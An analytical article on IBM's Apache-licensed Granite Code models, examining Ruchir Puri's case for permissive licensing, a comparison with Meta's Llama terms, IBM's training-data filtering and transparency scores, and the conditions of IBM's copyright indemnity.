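# Ruchir Puri on IBM's open Granite code models and the case for permissive licensing

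## The May 2024 release and Puri's argument about licences

Granite Code is a family of language models that write, repair and explain computer code. IBM released it in May 2024 in four sizes, from 3 to 34 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the work. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, publicly argued for that choice. In Puri's view, a model is open only if it carries a well-known licence that the model's developer does not own. Alongside the licence, he emphasised performance and openness about the training data.

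In Foreign Press USA's *Foreign Press in Conversation with IBM Chief Scientist Dr. Ruchir Puri*, Puri describes a career that ran from testing silicon chips, through chip design and the software that automates it, to AI systems and agents. He leads IBM's work on coding assistants, according to TFiR's *IBM open sources Granite AI models*. He is also one of two corresponding authors on *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper that presents the family, but the paper has 46 authors, so its wording is not necessarily his.

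### What IBM released

IBM released eight models, with a base and an instruct version in each of four sizes (3, 8, 20 and 34 billion parameters). The base versions continue a given text, while IBM trained the instruct versions further to follow requests. The training code covered 116 programming languages. IBM put the models on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers commonly download models and code. It also put them on its own commercial platform, watsonx.ai, and on RHEL AI, a platform from its subsidiary Red Hat. Puri expected the 8-billion-parameter model to suit many business uses because of its mix of size, running cost and capability.

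IBM was already selling a family of coding tools called Watsonx Code Assistant. ITPro's *IBM just open sourced these generative AI coding models* reports that these tools use the same base models IBM published. The version for IBM's Z mainframes uses a 20-billion-parameter Granite model to help companies turn old COBOL programs into modern services. So IBM gave away the model and kept charging for the tools and contract terms around it.

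In such a release, the maker publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever its licence and whether or not the maker discloses the training data. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the maker's service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026).

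Downloadable weights come with a licence. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows use, change and resale on light conditions, such as keeping notices. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also allows these, but anyone who distributes a derived work must share it on the same terms. This duty is what distinguishes copyleft from permissive licences, according to Wikipedia's *Apache License*. A custom licence is one the model's maker wrote, often with limits on use.

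### Puri's argument

At the launch, Puri said in a statement carried by TFiR that the open community could build on the models "without any restrictions — for research, commercial use cases, and beyond". He gave his reasons at IBM's Think conference in 2024, in a conversation that the analyst firm RedMonk recorded with him and Matt Hicks, the chief executive of Red Hat.

Puri said that plenty of models were called open, but that a model with a "boutique license", his term for a custom one, is "not really open". He said a truly open model comes with a "well known license not owned by the entity themselves", such as Apache 2. He mentioned Llama, Gemini and Gemma together, which was somewhat imprecise, because Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were open-weight models under custom licences, while Gemini is Google's closed family.

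Puri then argued that outside researchers make an open base model stronger ("never bet against hungry graduate students") and that everyone who builds on it benefits, just as in software. Enterprises add their own data, which he thinks is where the real value lies, and keep the resulting private model. He added that none of this helps if the model performs badly, and compared such a model to a wonderfully flexible car that does not work.

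Puri's argument starts with a rule about who wrote the licence, leaving aside what it permits. Taken literally, the rule would allow the GPL and the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use, since these are well known and don't belong to a model maker. It would also exclude a custom licence more generous than Apache. Puri therefore also needs to require that the licence be permissive, which he does in his launch statement.

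Outside authorship by itself makes the licence predictable. A company's lawyers have probably read Apache 2.0 before, and although IBM could pick another licence for its next model, it cannot quietly rewrite this one. Puri does not make this point explicitly in the conversation. Mishra and colleagues come closer, complaining that the terms of other open models "can encumber and complicate an enterprise's ability to use a model".

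Puri's forecast that a community will contribute to the models depends on goodwill. Under Apache a firm can take the model, improve it, sell the result and give nothing back, whereas a copyleft licence would oblige it to share whatever it distributed. Other IBM executives also expect people to contribute. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive, told reporters at Think that people contribute only to what is clearly open source, and that rival vendors were "using the term open just for marketing purposes", according to VentureBeat (2024). In Fierce Network's *IBM's new generation of models carves a path for open-source AI*, Rob Thomas, IBM's head of software, credits permissive licensing with contribution, community and wide distribution.

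None of the three men gives a figure for outside contributions. Some evidence comes from IBM's answers in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford research centre's grading of AI developers on disclosure. IBM counts millions of public downloads of Granite. The feedback it receives, however, consists mainly of bugs in configuration files, trouble with chat templates and requests for new features. That is useful help, but it is some way from graduate students making the base model stronger. Some of them may be doing so in derived models that never come back to IBM. (IBM and Red Hat were promoting a tool for exactly such contributions, InstructLab, at the same conference.)

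### Apache 2.0 against the Llama licence

Apache 2.0 dates from January 2004, long before anyone applied it to model weights. Under the text reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor gives every recipient a perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the work. Each contributor also licenses any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. In return, people who pass the work on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may put their own terms on their own modifications.

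Meta's licence for Llama 3, dated 18 April 2024, was the obvious custom licence to compare with Granite's. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) marks the changes between Meta's licence and the version it issued three months later.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3 licence, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Perpetual and irrevocable | Meta may end it for breach; the user must then delete the model |
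| Patents and lawsuits | Express patent licence, which ends if the user brings a patent suit over the work | Covers Meta's rights in the model; every right ends if the user sues, alleging that Llama or its output infringes the user's rights |
| Passing the model on | Include the licence, mark changed files, keep notices | Include the agreement and a notice, display "Built with Meta Llama 3", start the name of any derived model with "Llama 3" |
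| Purpose of use | No limits | Meta's acceptable use policy applies |
| Improving other language models | No limits | Forbidden, except for Llama 3 and its derivatives |
| Size of the user | No limits | Above 700 million monthly users, a separate licence from Meta |
| Warranty | None | None |
| Third-party claims | The user protects contributors only where the user has chosen to offer others a warranty or similar cover | The user must indemnify Meta for claims over its use or distribution |

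Both licences let a company modify the model and sell products built on it, and Meta's terms state that the company owns its modifications. The last step of Puri's argument, adding private data to a shared base model, therefore works under either licence for most firms. Apache gives more security, because a company that has spent a year adapting Granite does not have to worry that IBM will end its rights and tell it to delete the result.

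A hypothetical messaging service shows how the two licences differ. Suppose it had 650 million monthly users in March 2024 and 720 million in June. It wants to add a coding helper to its app, then use the helper's answers to train a second, cheaper language model that is built on neither Granite nor Llama. With Granite-20B-Code it may do both. If it later distributes the Granite model itself, it must give recipients the licence text and the notices.

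The company may launch the helper with Llama 3 because it was under the limit of 700 million users in March, the calendar month before the model's release. It must display the "Built with" line. It may not train the second model, because the licence forbids using Llama 3's output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban when it released Llama 3.1 in July, but the limit for that release applies to the user count in June, when the company was over 700 million. The company can either stay on Llama 3 and accept the ban or ask Meta for a Llama 3.1 licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion.

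The user limit goes back to Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a move to lock out rivals. Few firms will reach the limit. The training ban was the more practical obstacle, since companies often train one model on another's output. IBM does this too. It told Stanford CRFM that Granite-34B-Code-Instruct was among the models that generated training text for later Granite versions. The episode also supports Puri's suspicion of licences that belong to a model's maker, because Meta changed an important term within about three months and users had no say, although the change favoured them.

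Meta kept the user limit and the acceptable use policy in the terms for Llama 3.2 and in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* of April 2025. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered its older Gemma models, required anyone who passed a model on to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with the next user.

Both companies have since moved towards Puri's position for at least some of their models. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) recommends the licence for its "well-understood terms", which is close to Puri's point. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta put Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Because both companies had previously written their own terms, their change is better evidence for Puri's position than anything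 IBM's executives say, though it also leaves IBM with less to set Granite apart.

### Do IBM's own restrictions bind people who download the weights?

"Without any restrictions" is a little too strong even for Apache 2.0, which has notice requirements. It is harder to reconcile with the lists of forbidden uses that IBM also publishes. The longest, which IBM quoted to Stanford CRFM, applies to foundation models on watsonx. Clients may not use them for mass surveillance or racial profiling, to spread false or obscene content, to impersonate people deceptively, or to produce malware. They also may not leave decisions entirely to a model in critical processes, or where life, property or legal rights are at risk.

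These terms apply only to customers of IBM's service. The list refers to use of foundation models in connection with "this Cloud Service", and IBM states in the same answer that it imposes no restrictions on model behaviour when people obtain Granite as open source. Those users get an advisory guide to recommended and discouraged uses. People who run Granite through another company's service, such as Replicate, have to follow that company's rules.

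By August 2026 IBM was telling "all IBM Granite model users" on its *Granite* page not to use the models to generate output that violates anyone's copyright. The IBM page of March 2026 had no such instruction. The instruction follows a passage on the legal protection that IBM gives its watsonx customers, but its wording covers all users.

The condition probably does not bind people who only downloaded the weights. IBM offers the models on the same page under Apache 2.0, which contains no such condition, and a later web page cannot easily add one to an irrevocable grant. In its guidance on naming derived models, IBM also tells people that they may use, modify and distribute Granite on Apache's terms. IBM has not explained how the sentence and the licence fit together, so some doubt remains, but it makes little practical difference because copyright law forbids infringement whatever the page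 says. IBM's naming guidance uses the word "please" when asking developers to put "Granite" in the names of derived models, whereas Meta made its naming rule a condition of the Llama 3 licence.

Puri's phrase therefore describes the downloaded weights well in terms of what they may be used for, but it does not describe Granite as IBM's paying customers receive it. Those customers accept more restrictions than free users do, and in exchange they get a promise of legal cover that free users do not.

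### Misuse, and the power to recall a model

The most serious objection to Puri's case starts from that difference. IBM can forbid malware on watsonx and suspend a customer who writes it, but it can do neither once a stranger has downloaded Granite Code. The copyright grant is irrevocable and doesn't restrict what the models are used for. IBM also told Stanford CRFM that it has no external usage data for any channel through which it distributes Granite, so it would not see the misuse happening. It can't count on its safety tools either, because Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content, protects only those who choose to run it.

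IBM has a policy on critical misuse of its open-source Granite models, meaning use that leads to material harm in the real world. People report incidents to IBM's security team, which passes them to the Granite team. The Granite team tries to respond within 48 hours or as soon as possible, and IBM may then publish a disclosure. IBM can warn the public and change the next version, but this doesn't change the copies already in circulation.

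A permissive licence is less to blame for such misuse than it seems. Meta's right to end a Llama licence and demand deletion gives it real power over an identifiable company, but almost none over an anonymous criminal with a private copy, who was never going to respect the licence. A custom licence can usefully restrain careless or unscrupulous firms. Stopping determined attackers depends on whether the maker publishes the weights at all, and weights are published under both Apache and the Llama licence.

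Advocates of open models usually reply that a release should be judged by the risk it adds, meaning what an attacker could do with these weights that other available tools would not already allow. They also argue that outsiders can inspect and repair a model they can download, and that closed models leave control with a few companies. Hicks made a version of the last point to RedMonk when he said that if you can't change or train a tool, you feel "in service to it". In an essay that Fortune quoted in August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says he wants American open models to be the best in the world and calls for removing whatever makes it harder for them to compete.

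The reply that releasing the weights adds little risk is fairly strong for Granite Code. These are small models from 2024, IBM describes the wider Granite family as meant for lower-risk tasks, and much more capable open weights are now available. The reply gets weaker as models improve, and Meta's conduct reflects this. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta released the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in October 2026, after extra safety training and a check against its internal risk thresholds. Meta, which campaigns for open models, kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, gives security and performance as the stated reasons. Puri's argument about licences gives IBM no basis for deciding which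 models to withhold.

Puri does not answer the objection in the launch statement, the RedMonk conversation or the interview with Foreign Press USA. He comes closest in the interview, where he discusses IBM's guardian systems and says users should be able to set their own guardrails because "what is responsible in one use case is irresponsible in another". That is a sensible answer for a bank that wants to control what its chatbot says, but it does not address users who want to remove the guardrails.

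## What IBM disclosed about the training data

Puri told RedMonk that Granite Code came with "transparency of the data", by which he meant openness about how IBM built the models and "what data actually went into building these models". Mishra and colleagues write that developers of open models sometimes reveal little about their data sources and processing, which can erode trust in critical and regulated settings. A bank, for example, may want to know whether a coding assistant learned from code whose owners could object.

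Mishra and colleagues name the main datasets used to train the Granite code models and describe each filter applied to them. They don't give a complete list of sources or each one's share of the data. IBM did not publish the filtered training set, so outsiders can judge the method but can't check the files themselves.

### From GitHub to the training set

The code came from GitHub. IBM used two existing public datasets, GitHub Code Clean and StarCoderData, and added more public repositories and issues (the threads in which developers report and discuss bugs). Mishra and colleagues identified each file's programming language by its extension alone and kept 116 of more than 300 languages.

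IBM then applied simple quality rules, dropping files in which letters made up less than a quarter of the characters, HTML pages with little visible text, and JSON and YAML files shorter than 50 or longer than 5,000 characters. It also removed automatically generated text, bot comments and anything not in English from the issues.

The team used GitHub's API to look up the licence of the repository each code file came from, and kept the file only if that licence was permissive. They do not list the licences they counted as permissive.

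IBM then removed duplicates. To find exact copies, they computed a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical content, and kept one file per hash. To find near copies, they used a looser kind of fingerprint to group files that were probably alike, then measured the Jaccard similarity of each pair within a group, which is the number of distinct fragments the two files share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two files together. The threshold was 0.7, so if two scripts contain 100 distinct fragments between them and share 75, their similarity is 0.75 and one of them is removed.

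The last filters dealt with harmful and private content. The team counted hateful, abusive and profane keywords in each file and discarded files above a threshold. They used a model called StarPII to find names, email addresses, passwords and access keys, and replaced these with placeholders. They also scanned the code for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program.

### What the licence filter can miss

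IBM needed its own licence filter because GitHub Code Clean includes copyleft code. The dataset's card, Hugging Face's *github-code-clean*, labels the whole collection "apache-2.0" and does not list the licences of the code inside. But the script that loads the data, Hugging Face's *GitHub Code clean dataset*, lists 15 repository licences, including the copyleft GPL, AGPL and LGPL. The card for the larger collection it derives from, Hugging Face's *GitHub Code Dataset*, lists the same 15 and explains that each file carries the licence of its repository. StarCoderData, by contrast, derives from the 3.1-terabyte collection of permissively licensed code that Kocetkov, Li and colleagues describe in *The Stack*.

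Looking up licences by repository is a sensible way to sort millions of files, but it depends on developers labelling their repositories correctly. If a developer copies a file from a GPL project into a personal repository and puts an MIT licence on the whole repository, the lookup returns "MIT" and the file passes, even though the developer had no right to relicense it.

Deduplication doesn't catch the copy either. Judging by the order in which Mishra and colleagues describe the steps, the licence filter has already removed the GPL original, so the copy has nothing to match. IBM could catch some of these files by scanning each file's opening comments for a GPL notice, or by comparing the files it kept with the ones it rejected. The paper describes neither check. Without the training set, nobody outside IBM can count how many such files got through.

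Even a perfect licence filter would not solve the problem of attribution, because permissive licences still require users to keep notices. If Granite reproduces a long passage from an MIT-licensed project, the user gets the code without the notice and may breach the licence by shipping it. To avoid this, the user would need a tool that traces the output back to its source. The privacy filter could make the problem slightly worse if it strips authors' names from copyright notices, and Mishra and colleagues don't mention an exception for those.

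IBM has also described its data too generously. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that researchers "avoided copyrighted content" when they collected data for the Granite family. That can't be literally true of the code, because code under the MIT or Apache licence is normally copyrighted, and the licence is the owner's permission to use it.

### Web text and instruction data

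Mishra and colleagues describe the licence filter only for code files. The models also learned from ordinary text, and the team handled that differently.

| Data | Sources named | Licence check described | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code files | GitHub Code Clean, StarCoderData, further public repositories | Yes, by repository | Yes |
| GitHub issues | Public issues on GitHub | No | Yes |
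| Natural language | Common Crawl, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, scientific papers, OpenWebMath, StackMathQA, FLAN, HelpSteer | No | No, because the sets were already processed |
| Instruction tuning | CommitPackFT, MathInstruct, MetaMathQA, HelpSteer, Open-Platypus and several sets of coding, database and function-calling tasks | Yes, by dataset | Not stated |

Natural-language text makes up a fifth of the 500 billion tokens (fragments of text) in the second phase of training. That is only about 100 billion tokens out of a total of 3.5 to 4.5 trillion, but the rights to this text are the least certain. Common Crawl is an archive of web pages, most of which carry no open licence. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange publish their text under Creative Commons licences with a share-alike condition, which works much like copyleft.

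The team was more careful with the data for the instruct models. Many developers train such models on text generated by OpenAI's models, which Mishra and colleagues say limits what enterprises can do with the result. They say they used only permissively licensed data. They removed two parts of MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, because the licence was unknown or ruled out commercial use, and they used a licence-filtered version of Open-Platypus. The list of datasets is still not quite complete. The paper's introduction mentions OASST, a set of conversations, but the section on instruction tuning omits it and refers to "few synthetically generated API calling datasets" without naming each one.

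This makes the paper's summary hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues write that IBM trained all the models on "license-permissible data", under the guidance of its corporate legal team. If the phrase means data under permissive licences, the pipeline they describe supports the claim for code and instruction data but not for web text. If it means data that IBM's lawyers considered permissible to train on, the claim could be true of all the data, but it would then reflect IBM's legal judgement and give very little information about the licences.

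IBM's later documentation page for Granite Code changes this wording, describing the models as "trained in a transparent manner" and in line with IBM's ethics principles. It still gives the models' own licence, Apache 2.0, but does not mention the training data's licences or the legal team. IBM gives no reason for the change. The earlier phrase is a vague claim about the data, but someone with access could test it. A customer who needs an assurance about the data's licences will find more in the paper than on the documentation page.

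### Granite Code against two definitions of openness

The European Open Source AI Index's *Granite Code* (2026) is one of the few outside assessments of the code models. It covers the July 2024 revision of the 20-billion-parameter instruct model. The index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, records that IBM shared the weights and data and chose a recognised open-source licence. It also records that IBM's repository contains no training code and that "some data sources are well-documented, but not all".

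The entry gives IBM generous credit for sharing its data, linking to three public datasets for the base model: OpenWebMath, GitHub Code Clean and StarCoderData. These are the datasets as they were before IBM filtered them. GitHub Code Clean still contains the GPL files that IBM says it removed, and it lacks the additional repositories that IBM collected.

The gaps matter more under the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences, published it in October 2024, five months after IBM released Granite Code. The definition covers data, code and weights. Developers must list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties and say where to get it, though they do not have to publish all their training data. They must also publish the code that specifies how they processed the data and trained the model,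 according to the passage quoted in *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, a post on the Initiative's forum.

Granite Code meets the requirement for weights. It partly meets the one for code, because IBM has released Data Prep Kit, the software it used to prepare the training data, under Apache 2.0. The forum post describes this release as encouraging. However, the training code is missing, and the paper mentions only "representative datasets" and unnamed "additional public code repositories" rather than giving a full list. On this evidence, Granite Code is an open-weight model with an open-source licence, but not open-source AI as the Initiative defines it.

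The Initiative's test is stricter than Puri's rule about licences, and IBM is one of many developers that fail it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Full release is possible, though. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

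IBM prefers to cite the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades a release into one of three classes by how much of it the maker publishes. Class III requires the weights, architecture and documentation, including a description of the data. Class II also requires the training code, and Class I adds the training data. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* states that Granite qualifies for Class III, "an achievement not met by many model providers". That may be true, but Class III is the lowest class. IBM makes the claim for Granite in general, and the missing training code would keep Granite Code out of the higher classes in any case.

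### The Stanford transparency scores

IBM's best-known credential comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds a model, the model itself and its use after release. For the 2024 and 2025 editions, the researchers asked companies to submit a report on their main model. They score each indicator, discuss the results with the company and add up the points. A company earns a point for disclosing the relevant information, even if it discloses that it does not do the thing in question.

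*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in any edition. The average for 13 companies was about 41. IBM met six indicators that no other company did. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

Neither of IBM's scores is for Granite Code. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that the index published in May 2024, the month Granite Code was released, assessed granite.13b, a general language model. Red Hat's detailed breakdown of Granite training data also covers the first version of that model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) names Granite 3.3 as the model assessed, although several of IBM's answers about data and computing power refer to Granite 3.0 or 4.0. The scores are evidence about IBM's general disclosure habits. There is some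 continuity in the data, since IBM told Stanford CRFM that StarCoderData and GitHub Code Clean were among the five largest public sources for its later models.

IBM earned a point in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) for naming 20 data sources for granite.13b. It got no points for disclosing the data's copyright status, its licence status or whether it contained personal information. The assessors wrote that IBM had provided the sources, but that it was "unclear" whether they included licensed data.

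In 2025 IBM earned all 20 points for training data, but that score doesn't settle the licence questions IBM failed in 2024, which are the ones closest to Puri's argument. The assessors had rewritten the indicators, and the new list has no separate item for copyright or licence status. The new items cover where the data came from, how the company processed it and whether an outsider could find it. IBM clearly disclosed more than before, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the assessors made several indicators stricter.

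The index also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it had acquired no new human-generated data. Yet IBM Research says it worked with one company, DataForce, to collect safety data, and that examples from people at another, Defined.ai, helped train add-ons for Granite. The two statements may refer to different models, but a reader cannot tell from IBM's answers.

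The wider results support Puri's decision to treat data transparency separately from the licence. Developers of open-weight models scored better on average than developers of closed ones, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which publish weights, averaged only 30. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the paper's view that enterprise customers want to know about the data. However, Wan and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on how much effort a company put into its report.

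IBM could disclose more than it has. Petros Zerfos, who leads data engineering for IBM's generative AI and co-wrote the Granite Code paper, told IBM Research that the company tracks "the full lineage and provenance of the exact documents used for training". It has since published machine-readable metadata about the datasets behind Granite 4.0, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. IBM does not distribute the training data itself, which it says is to respect licensing restrictions on the data it acquired. Apart from Red Hat staff, the only outsider IBM names as having direct access is Schellman, which audited its AI management. A customer who wants to know whether a particular project's code went into Granite Code has to ask IBM.

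## Indemnity and what it covers

A customer who cannot check a model's training data still bears the legal risk from it. Suppose a coding assistant gives a developer sixty lines that closely match someone's copyrighted project, and the developer's company ships them in its product. The project's owner can sue the company, which in the United States can infringe copyright without intending to. An intellectual property indemnity is a contractual promise to cover a customer's costs if a third party brings such a suit. Its value depends on how likely the suit is to succeed and on the conditions attached to the promise.

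### What the courts have decided

The main American case about AI and code began in 2022, when programmers who had published open-source code sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. Their complaint gives examples in which Copilot reproduced their code "essentially verbatim", without the copyright notice or licence terms. They argued that this violated section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing such information without permission.

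The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that claim on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury and so could bring the claim. They lost because Copilot, as they described it, writes new code that never contained the notices, rather than removing them from an existing copy.

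The programmers also had a legal theory about the code used in training, but the court refused to consider it because they had not given enough notice of it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Another plaintiff could still raise it, and it could matter for Granite because IBM's privacy filter may have removed names from copyright notices before training.

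*Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. Mullin wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case. The win is narrow for a company that ships AI-written code, because the court did not decide whether near-verbatim output infringes copyright. By the time of the appeal, the complaint contained no copyright infringement claim, only the DMCA claim and two breach-of-contract claims, and the contract claims were not part of the appeal.

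Judges are still deciding whether training itself is lawful. One federal judge in California held that Meta's training on books without the authors' consent was fair use, an American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Thirteen authors have asked that judge for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In June 2025 another California judge, William Alsup, ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

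Music publishers are suing Anthropic as well, partly under the DMCA. Anthropic cited the GitHub decision to the judge the day after it came out, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge set a hearing for 21 October 2026 on both sides' requests for a ruling without trial.

### What IBM promises

In September 2023, about eight months before it released Granite Code, IBM extended its standard intellectual-property indemnity to the watsonx models it develops itself. IBM names two families of these models on its Granite page, Granite and Slate. The Slate models analyse text rather than write it. IBM says it does not cap its liability under the indemnity. It also does not require customers to indemnify IBM for their use of its models, a requirement it says some other providers impose.

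IBM's promise not to ask for an indemnity in return may depend on which contract the customer signs. TermScout, a service that reviews commercial contracts, finds that customers owe no indemnity under IBM's Client Relationship Agreement, the contract IBM refers customers to in its model documentation. But TermScout lists indemnification obligations for customers under IBM's Cloud Services Agreement.

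IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), the British public-sector version of the first contract, commits IBM to defend a customer if a third party claims that an IBM product infringes a patent or copyright, and to pay what a court finally awards or what IBM agrees in a settlement. The customer must promptly tell IBM about the claim, supply information and let IBM control the defence. IBM's liability for other claims is limited to 125% of what the customer paid for the product, counting at most 12 months of recurring charges. That limit does not apply to infringement payments. The American federal version, IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for Programs* (2023), makes the same exception but sets the general limit at 100% of what the customer paid.

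A clause about the product does not necessarily protect a customer against claims over the text or code a model produces. IBM deals with this separately. The licence that IBM (2025) published for watsonx Orchestrate On-Prem, its software for building AI agents, extends the indemnity to output on six conditions:

- The customer had a paid subscription when it generated the output.
- It had switched on all the filters and logging that IBM recommends, and it gives IBM the resulting records on request.
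- It was using a supported version of the model.
- It was using the model within its own enterprise and in line with the model's published purpose.
- It takes reasonable steps that IBM requests to limit the damage, which may mean no longer using the output.
- It had no reasonable basis to know that the output infringed or was likely to.

These terms apply to one product, so customers of other products should check the terms for theirs. However, *Models*, IBM's guide to its document-conversion service, describes the indemnity's extension to output as applying to IBM-developed models available from watsonx.ai generally.

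Under the British contract, IBM is not responsible for claims based on other companies' products, items IBM did not provide, or violations of third-party rights caused by the customer's own content. It also does not cover claims over an old version of a product if the current version would have avoided them. The British contract does not explicitly exclude altered or combined products, but TermScout's review of the Client Relationship Agreement lists modifications and combinations among the exclusions.

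IBM's clauses cover claims that a product or its output infringes a patent or copyright. The programmers who sued GitHub alleged breach of contract and the removal of notices, and it is doubtful that either counts as infringement under IBM's wording. IBM's uncapped indemnity might therefore not protect a customer who faced a similar suit.

### One bank, four ways to get the model

The licence and the indemnity are separate documents, and a company can have one without the other. For example, a bank that wants the 8-billion-parameter instruct model to help its developers write a mobile app could have the licence without the indemnity.

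If the bank downloads the model free from Hugging Face, it gets the rights in Apache 2.0, which disclaims warranty and liability. IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* states that IBM does not indemnify models obtained from third-party repositories. If the sixty copied lines end up in the app, the bank pays for its own lawyers and any damages.

The bank gets the indemnity on watsonx because IBM treats its own models as part of the watsonx.ai service. The documentation lists the four Granite Code instruct models and two variants for database queries, but not the ordinary base versions. The protection can be very cheap, since 100 million tokens a month would cost the bank about $64, or $763 a year, at the listed price of $0.000636 per thousand tokens. If the bank's contract used the British formula, IBM's liability for most other failures would be capped at about $954, but its payments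 for infringement claims would be unlimited.

IBM would then defend the bank against a copyright claim over the sixty lines, if the bank had kept the filters and logs on and met the other conditions. IBM might also ask the bank to take the code out of the app. The bank would probably have to pay to rewrite it, and the contract rules out compensation for lost profits. The requirement to use the model within the enterprise should not be a problem for a bank whose own staff write the app, but it could be for a software firm that built Granite into a product for its customers.

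A bank that gets the model through RHEL AI, Red Hat's supported product, needs indemnity from Red Hat, because IBM's documentation limits IBM's own indemnity to models accessed from watsonx.ai. When Red Hat introduced RHEL AI in May 2024, it advertised support and indemnity for the included Granite models. The bank should check that its subscription still provides both, and that the indemnity covers the particular code model and its output.

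Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the bank's own code, is the hardest case. A free download carries no indemnity from IBM, whether or not the bank fine-tunes it. If the bank fine-tunes on IBM's platform, the outcome may depend on where the copied lines came from. The Orchestrate licence treats tuning data as the customer's content, so the bank is responsible if the lines came from a contractor's code that the bank had no right to use. If they came from Granite's original training, the bank has a better claim to protection, but IBM could still argue that the modification exclusion applies.

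The bank could gather some evidence by giving the same prompt to the original model. If that model produces the same lines, its training is the more likely source. Because IBM published the weights, the bank can keep an unaltered copy for as long as it likes. But only IBM can search the training set.

IBM's indemnity most clearly covers models that customers have not modified. This is awkward for Puri's wider argument that most of the value comes from the private data companies add to an open model. IBM encourages companies to add that data. The announcement that introduced the indemnity, carried in Kalkine Media's *IBM Announces Availability of watsonx Granite Model Series*, said that businesses could use their proprietary data with IBM's base models to build a model unique to them.

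Puri discussed indemnification in 2025 on Making Data Simple, a podcast hosted by Al Martin, an IBM vice president for technical sales. The page for the episode, *Dr. Ruchir Puri on the Next Frontier*, lists a segment of about a minute and a half on how IBM handles risk and accountability. Only the show notes are available, without a transcript. They describe indemnification as a matter of trust as well as law, in the host's words rather than Puri's. It is unclear from the notes whether Puri discussed the exclusions.

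### Closed vendors make similar promises

Indemnity does not favour open models, because buyers of closed ones can get it too. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that it would defend paying Copilot customers against copyright claims, provided they used its filters. Google announced cover for its training data and generated output in October, and OpenAI announced its Copyright Shield in November. Anthropic included an indemnity in its commercial terms from January 2024. These announcements do not show which company's current contract is best, because that depends on caps and exclusions that the companies can revise.

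Like IBM, the coding-tool seller Sourcegraph gives enterprise customers an uncapped indemnity, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The customer must have a signed order form, use the latest version and apply any filters Sourcegraph provides, much as IBM requires.

IBM's indemnity is also tied to the less open way of getting its models. Under the Orchestrate licence, customers may not extract the weights of any model or use IBM's models separately from the program, whereas anyone may download Granite's weights from Hugging Face and use them on their own. A customer with the indemnity therefore uses the model on terms much like a closed vendor's.

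IBM's best reply is that the licence, the disclosed data and the indemnity support one another. It presents the indemnity as evidence that it develops and tests its models rigorously. This argument has some force, because an uncapped indemnity would be expensive for a company that expected its training data to cause many lawsuits. Disclosure also helps buyers judge how likely a claim is. That matters even to indemnified customers, who may still have to withdraw a product and absorb the lost sales.

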